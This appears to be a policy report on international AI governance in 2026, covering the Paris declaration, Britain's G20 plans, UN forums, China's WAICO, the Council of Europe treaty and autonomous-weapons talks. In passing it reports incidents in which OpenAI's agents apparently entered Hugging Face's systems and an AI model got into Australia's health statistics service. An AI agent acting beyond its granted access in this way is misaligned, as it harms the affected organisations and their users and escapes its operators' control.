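| Neither | United States, China, India and most other countries |

Even the list of signatories for Paris is uncertain. The Dutch government names nine governments and nine companies. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments, leaving out Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and adds a tenth company, Sakana AI. The Élysée lists all three missing countries among those whose leaders took part, which makes the Dutch list more plausible. The Canadian version also omits the word "verification" from a list of urgent tasks. The differences may just be late edits, but nobody can hold a government to a promise if official sources disagree about whether it signed. The host could settle this by keeping one dated list.

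The United States and China have about 90 percent of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers, according to estimates cited by the UN's scientific panel. The governments that signed either text therefore have at most about a tenth of it together. Company signatures partly make up for this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed in Paris although the US government did not, so the declaration applies to some of the most capable American models.

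The other company signatories were Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Mistral and Synthesia. Hugging Face does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so signing gives it a possible source of warnings that it lacked in the summer. But Google, Meta, Musk's SpaceXAI and every Chinese developer did not sign. Of the four developers whose models the German Marshall Fund linked to this year's incidents, only OpenAI and Anthropic promised in Paris to share warnings.

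Google signed the White House accord in September and the Dumfries House Principles in December, so it does not reject all such promises. It has not publicly explained why it stayed out of this one. The French government should ask, since a company may object to a single clause that the signatories could change.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised in September to admit outside evaluators, so their later openness is weak evidence that the declaration had any effect. Mistral is a better test, because by June it had not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul. In November it promised to disclose its models' known risks. If it publishes a detailed account of them within a year, the declaration may deserve some of the credit, although European law also pushes companies to disclose such risks.

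The American government already reviews models before release, in a process the German Marshall Fund calls "strident, if nominally 'voluntary'", so it does not object to testing itself. President Trump has rejected calls to slow down and wrote that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Washington probably wants to make the decisions about American models itself. If so, it would not have signed in Paris even if the wording had been softer, but it might still take part in technical work. The declaration gives a role to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, to which the United States already belongs.

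Scott (2026) writes in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that it is unclear how effective the promises can be without the two leading powers. An earlier essay, Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), argues that rapid progress towards global governance may be politically possible only in a crisis. The summer's incidents were serious enough to produce two coalitions but not to bring in the United States or China. A small group can still prepare for a worse event by testing incident forms and evaluation methods, because governments in a hurry will copy these sooner than write their own.

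### Signs of follow-up

By early December no signatory appears to have announced the common framework, the repository or a new whistleblower channel. Less than four weeks had passed, so this is not yet a failure. Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reported the clearest related step, Norway's plan to make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027. Norway announced this before the leaders met in Paris, so the declaration did not cause it.

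Part of both texts could still be carried out through the Norwegian plan. At least six of the eight Nordic and Baltic countries signed the Call. They could agree on one form for reporting AI incidents and test it among themselves, which would be easier than persuading 21 countries at once.

Outsiders can also set the dates that the diplomats left out. The Paris Declaration has 18 government and company signatories on the Dutch list, few enough for a researcher to write to each of them. The researcher could ask whether a whistleblower channel is open, who evaluates the company's best model and when it last rehearsed a shutdown. Publishing the answers every six months, with a blank for anyone who did not reply, would cost a funder very little and help distinguish signatories that changed something from those that only attended.

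### Britain's plan for the G20

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants an agreement among a much larger group. In September he told the UN General Assembly that AI would be at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and that Britain would seek common global principles and standards, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). The G20 consists of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. Its leaders are due to meet in Manchester on November 27–28, 2027, according to Sputnik's *媒体：2027年G20峰会主题将是制定人工智能全球标准* (2026), which cites The Economist.

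Burnham's proposed "Manchester Compact" would ask for human ability to intervene in AI systems, incident reports and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Much of this is already in the Paris Declaration. The compact would add something if it brought in new governments or included the dates and checks that the declaration lacks. Doing both will be difficult, for the same reasons as in any large group.

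Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Burnham presents Britain as an "honest broker". Britain would mediate between the United States and China, drawing on the research of its AI Security Institute. Burnham has acknowledged that finding terms both countries will accept is not easy, and Trump's opposition to global rules on AI makes it harder. At least eight of the G20's 19 countries have signed the Call or the Paris Declaration, but the United States, China, India and Russia are not among them.

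People disagree about whether Britain needs the United States and China to take part. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on guardrails against loss of control but needs both countries on board. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), relaying a report by Politico, describes the plan as a "coalition of the willing" and lists American reservations and a tight timetable among its obstacles. Whether the two countries are needed depends on what coalition members promise to do. Members can set up whistleblower channels and publish test results without them, but a limit on how fast AI develops would achieve little unless they joined.

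Britain could therefore prepare two texts. All G20 members could sign a short statement that people must stay in control of AI, and those willing could also sign an annex with dates, named officials and a public progress report. The short statement would keep the two powers in the discussion, and neither could weaken the annex by refusing to sign it. There is some precedent for going ahead without the United States. It boycotted the 2025 G20 summit in Johannesburg, and most of the other members adopted a declaration anyway.

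The weak point in Britain's case is that it has no dedicated AI law of its own. The government will seek international agreement before introducing one, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting could spare developers from following two sets of rules. But if Manchester produces no agreement, Britain will have lost a year, and it will find it harder to ask others for mandatory checks it has not adopted itself. A short British law requiring developers to report serious incidents would give the negotiators a tested measure to offer.

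### Cooperation against a rival

The United States does join coalitions that strengthen its position against China. In November it agreed with eight partners to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks that are exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. (The reporter whose question drew China's criticism of such groups counted nine partners.)

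Such an accord is easier to reach than the Paris Declaration because its members share a commercial and military interest, and the party that stands to lose is not part of the negotiations. The accord is a form of cooperation on AI, but its stated purpose is to protect supplies. It has no known limits on what its members' own companies build.

Such an accord may make a wider safety agreement harder to reach, as the American chip controls do, and any country that joins will find it harder to act as a broker.

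Governments that control parts of the chip supply chain could also use that control to promote AI safety. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that make the most advanced chips, and Japanese companies supply essential materials. The Netherlands and Japan both signed the Paris Declaration. Together with the United States, they could require buyers of large numbers of AI chips to report where the chips are and accept inspections, which would help verify compliance with a future limit on training. China would have reason to cooperate only if the same rule applied to American buyers.

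## Bringing every country in through the United Nations and other open institutions

About 25 governments signed the Call for Control or the Paris Declaration, and the United Nations has 193 members. Most of the other countries have no frontier AI company and no part in the talks between the United States and China. They can cooperate on AI mainly through institutions open to every state, or at least to any state that accepts their terms. These institutions give small countries a voice, but most work slowly, and none has yet limited what a frontier company may build.

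### Why countries without frontier companies matter

An AI incident can harm a country that has no AI industry to regulate. Rules for Australian developers could not have kept OpenAI's model out of Australia's health statistics service in June, because OpenAI is a California company.

Countries without AI developers can also undermine rules that others make. If the United States and the EU capped the computing power a company may use for training, the company could look for a data centre in a country with cheap electricity and no cap. A limit therefore has to cover the countries developers might move to as well as those they already work in.

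These countries' markets give them some influence if they act together. If each of 50 countries provided half a percent of an AI company's revenue, the company could leave any one of them with little loss, but defying a safety rule that all 50 adopted would put a quarter of its revenue at risk. These countries also have knowledge that developers lack. The AI safety institutes needed native speakers to check their tests, and few engineers in San Francisco would notice a dangerous medical mistranslation in Tigrinya.

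Every country has one vote in the UN General Assembly. In this September's general debate, 128 of the 194 statements mentioned AI, up from five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

Many of these governments worry at least as much about missing out on AI as about losing control of it. They want computing power, training for their engineers and officials, and a say in rules that they would otherwise have to adopt from abroad. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections in return for a right to peaceful nuclear technology. A similar AI agreement could offer computing power to countries that report incidents and inspect the data centres on their soil. It could also lead to similar grievances,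 since many members of the nuclear treaty complain that the nuclear powers never kept their own promise to pursue disarmament.

### A worldwide meeting that cannot make rules

In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN members committed to a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, in the resolution that also created the UN's scientific panel. According to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, the Dialogue's mandate is to "discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned", with the aim of using AI for development and closing digital divides. The Dialogue cannot adopt rules.

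Diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the Dialogue in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. More than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Secretary-General António Guterres told them that the world's societies were undergoing an experiment "without a plan, and without consent", as United Nations in Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust* reports.

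The main output was a summary by the co-chairs, which commits nobody. They saw four areas of emerging agreement, listed in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI has great promise for development, if countries weigh it against the risks and build their own capacity
- gaps in computing power, data and skills decide who benefits, and closing them takes investment
- human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life
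- no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

None of the four mentions loss of human control or a limit on frontier models. That probably reflects most delegations' priorities, and it makes the Dialogue a poor place to negotiate the pace of AI development. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, still see the Dialogue as a rare opportunity while other routes to cooperation are closing.

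The companies have not made much use of it. Oweke, who helped negotiate the Dialogue's creation, complains that the companies keep asking governments to unite on AI safety but have "failed to show up in any meaningful ways" when the UN discusses it. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes this remark but also mentions a new commission at the UN's telecommunications agency, whose members include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

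The United States is willing to talk about AI at the UN but opposes giving the UN any authority over it. The day before the General Assembly launched the Dialogue in September 2025, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said his government would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. A year later President Trump told the Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

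The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027. Oweke says governments cannot review the mandates of the Dialogue and the panel until 2027 or 2028, so neither is likely to gain new powers before then.

### What speakers asked of the Security Council

The Security Council can make decisions that bind every UN member if at least nine of its 15 members vote in favor and none of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) votes against. Britain arranged the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States arranged the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). On September 23, 2026, France convened the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control.

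The table draws on Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026), and Borenstein and Peltz's Associated Press report *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (2026).

| Speaker | Main requests or position |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, UN scientific panel | A common definition of AI incidents, shared reporting, licences for frontier AI |
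| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast incident reports, secure channels for warnings |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, ways to verify promises, common safety tests, notice of serious incidents |
| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Mandatory sharing of complete records of what agents did, more open-source AI |
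| France | Regulation of AI by the international community |
| Britain | One set of global standards, with the G20 as the place to discuss them |
| United States | No pause and no new global governance structure |

All four invited experts and executives wanted some form of shared incident reporting or disclosure, though they disagree about much else. Delangue's version is the most demanding. His company, Hugging Face, counted about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over five days. Other defenders would learn far more from a complete record of those actions than from a press release, but the record might also reveal details that OpenAI considers confidential. Hugging Face earns its money from sharing AI models, so Delangue's call for more open-source AI is partly self-interested.

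Amodei presented the ban on biological weapons as one that all countries could support. The ban alone would add little, because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids developing such weapons by any method. That treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. Verification, which Amodei also requested, would therefore be more valuable than the ban, but much harder to achieve.

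Altman said that the most important decisions about AI "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). But the Council cannot limit American companies unless the US government agrees, and it does not appear to have adopted any text on AI by early December.

The Security Council might pass a narrower resolution requiring countries to stop people from using AI to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In April 2004, seven months after President George W. Bush proposed the idea, the Council required every country to outlaw attempts by terrorists and other private groups to acquire such weapons. The United States might accept a similar resolution on AI, since it would not slow American developers down. Several governments complained in 2004 that 15 countries were making law for all the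 others, and they would probably do so again.

### China's organisation in Shanghai

On July 16, 2026, ten days after the Dialogue opened, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. It gives countries without frontier AI companies another forum for cooperation. The founding members include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on July 31. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry announced the country's ratification in November and counted 38 founding members.

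WAICO is a legally independent organisation of governments, based in Shanghai. The agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), but it is not part of the UN system. Guterres attended the signing, which gave WAICO some prestige but no legal tie to the UN. WAICO was still not fully running in November, when the ministry spoke of working to get it into physical operation.

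When China's premier, Li Qiang, presented the idea in 2025, the offer included training, joint research and shared open-source models, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. In November the ministry again stressed practical cooperation and building skills in developing countries. Many governments have been asking for these things at the UN.

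People interpret China's purpose differently. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) describes WAICO as an answer to developing countries' calls to close the digital divide. Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business publication, sees an ambition to lead in global AI standards and infrastructure. Both can be true, because countries whose engineers trained on Chinese models will find Chinese standards convenient. China also says that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, and The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) notes that China does not oppose UN oversight. Yet China set up WAICO outside the UN. It will have more influence in WAICO than in the UN, and the United States has no vote there.

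Countries can join WAICO without siding with China on everything. Kazakhstan and South Africa signed the WAICO agreement in July and the Call for Control in September. WAICO may be just one more source of help for governments like these.

The published aims include developing AI safely, but the ministry has not mentioned any duty that WAICO would place on Chinese developers. A funder could judge the organisation in a year's time by how much computing power it has provided, how many people it has trained, and whether any Chinese company has accepted a safety rule because of it.

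### A binding treaty with wide exemptions

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has written the first AI treaty that legally binds the states that ratify it. The Council began with a feasibility study in 2019 and set up a drafting committee in 2022. Fifty-seven countries negotiated the text, according to Invezz's *US, Britain, and EU sign first international AI treaty for responsible development* (2024), and it opened for signature in September 2024.

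The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) requires the states that join it to make sure that the development and use of AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must give people a way to complain when an AI system seriously affects their rights, have the risks of AI systems assessed and reduced, and consider whether to ban or suspend some uses. Each state reports regularly to a conference of all the members, but the convention has no fines or court for states that fail to comply.

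The exemptions cover much of what worries people about frontier AI:

- National defence is outside the treaty.
- States need not apply it to activities that protect national security, as long as these respect international law.
- Research on systems that are not yet available for use is exempt, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- For private companies, each state may apply the treaty's duties directly or deal with the risks by other suitable measures.

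The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident shows how these clauses might work in practice. The agents were taking part in an internal test, so the research exemption would apply unless the test could have interfered with someone's rights. Hugging Face's users might argue that the test endangered their privacy. Even if they were right, the treaty would only require a government to address the risk, and the government could choose how.

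Nine countries, including the United States and Britain, signed the treaty on the first day, as did the EU. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine followed in 2025, bringing the total to at least 13 countries plus the EU. A state is bound only once it ratifies, and the treaty takes effect three to four months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. In March 2026, Wikipedia's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still described the treaty as not yet in effect, so it had not met these conditions by the end of November 2025. It does not appear to have taken effect since then. American ratification needs two-thirds of the Senate and is very unlikely under a president who rejects global control of AI.

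### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

The talks on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human involvement, show how slow an open institution can be. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with more than 120 members.

| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Governments agree to discuss the subject |
| 2014–2016 | Experts hold informal meetings |
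| 2017 | A formal group of government experts starts work |
| 2019 | Governments endorse 11 non-binding principles |
| 2021 | A review conference fails to agree on negotiating rules |
| 2023 | The expert group gets a mandate to work out elements of a possible agreement |
| 2026 | Governments decide to start drafting rules |

The delay comes mainly from the consensus rule, which lets any member block a step. Most governments wanted to move faster. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks on the subject in New York, with Russia among the three opposed. In Geneva, Russia's objection alone was enough to stop a negotiation.

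Governments decided on November 21, 2026, to draft the rules, but left open whether they will be legally binding. The United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules. Guterres had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026 banning weapons that operate without human control, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*.

Countries kept developing autonomous weapons during the talks. Kentaro Toyama, a professor of information technology, told Borenstein and Peltz that in August 2026 a Russian drone that apparently chose its own target killed three Ukrainians. The talks had some value, because governments agreed that the laws of war apply to such weapons and that people remain responsible for their use, but reaching that agreement probably did not need 13 years.

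Governments agreed to ban landmines more quickly. In 1996 the same convention produced only weak restrictions on them, so Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a full ban elsewhere. Fourteen months later 122 countries signed one. Members have since destroyed more than 55 million mines, although the United States, Russia and China never joined. But in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave because they feared attack by Russia. A ban on autonomous weapons without the main military powers could also have real effects among its members, but they might leave if they felt threatened.

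### A campaign with a deadline

Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the General Assembly in September 2025, several months before she became co-chair of the UN's scientific panel. CeSIA, the French group that later criticised the Paris Declaration, was one of its three organisers. More than 200 prominent people signed, including Nobel laureates, former heads of state and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do, with strong enforcement. The suggested examples included AI controlling nuclear weapons and copying itself without permission.

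Less than four weeks before the deadline, governments have no such agreement, and none seems likely in time. The closest thing to a red line is the understanding between Trump and Xi on military decisions, which covers only two countries and has no known enforcement.

Unlike most diplomats in 2026, the campaign set a clear deadline, but no government had accepted it, and it will clearly be missed. The Seoul deadline of 2025 worked better because the companies that had to write safety frameworks had agreed to it. The campaign also left governments to decide what the lines should be. It might get further next time by drafting one of them in full and finding a government to propose it at the Dialogue in May.

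### Legitimacy against speed

Supporters of the UN argue that people who bear the risks of AI should have a say in controlling it. Governments that had no part in writing a rule may also see it as a way to protect the countries leading in AI, which would make them less likely to enforce it. The Pakistani lawyer Nighat Dad accepts that the power to slow AI down sits "with a handful of AI companies" and the governments that host them. She told Stokel-Walker that the UN can still make sure the rest of the world is more than the track on which the AI race is run.

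People who want faster action object that 193 governments take too long to agree. The Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, points out that AI changes faster than diplomats can form a consensus. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, it will grow between 11-fold and 64-fold in two years, roughly the time the Council of Europe's committee took to draft its treaty. Oweke does not expect this autumn's events to change much at the UN in the short run.

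| Route | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons talks | 13 years | A decision to start drafting |
| Council of Europe treaty | 5 years from feasibility study to first signatures | Binding on states that ratify |
| Landmine ban | 14 months | Binding, but without the United States, Russia and China |
| WAICO | 1 year | An organisation with 29 first members |
| UN Global Dialogue | 10 months from resolution to Geneva meeting | A summary by the co-chairs |
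| Security Council resolution of 2004 | 7 months | Duties for every country |

How an institution makes decisions seems to matter more than how many countries belong to it. The 2004 resolution covers every UN member and took seven months, while more than 120 countries spent 13 years on autonomous weapons because each had a veto. The General Assembly can act by majority vote, but its resolutions on such matters are not binding. An institution open to all can be less representative than it looks if one government can block more than a hundred others.

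Only some tasks need nearly every country to take part. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, would leave national governments to handle what they can and give the UN problems that cross borders, such as detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them. A limit on AI training depends first on the few countries with frontier developers, and waiting for the rest would only delay it.

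A General Assembly resolution on AI incidents is a realistic target for a project that wants a result from the UN before 2028. Any member can propose one at any time, as Oweke notes. The resolution could define an AI incident and recommend a single reporting form, which would meet requests that Bengio and Altman both made in September. Russia would probably object, since its delegate told the Security Council that states should decide on controls nationally and that any dialogue must rest on consensus, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. But neither Russia nor the United States could block the vote. The form would be voluntary, but Australia, or any other country whose computers an agent had entered, could start using it the day after the vote.
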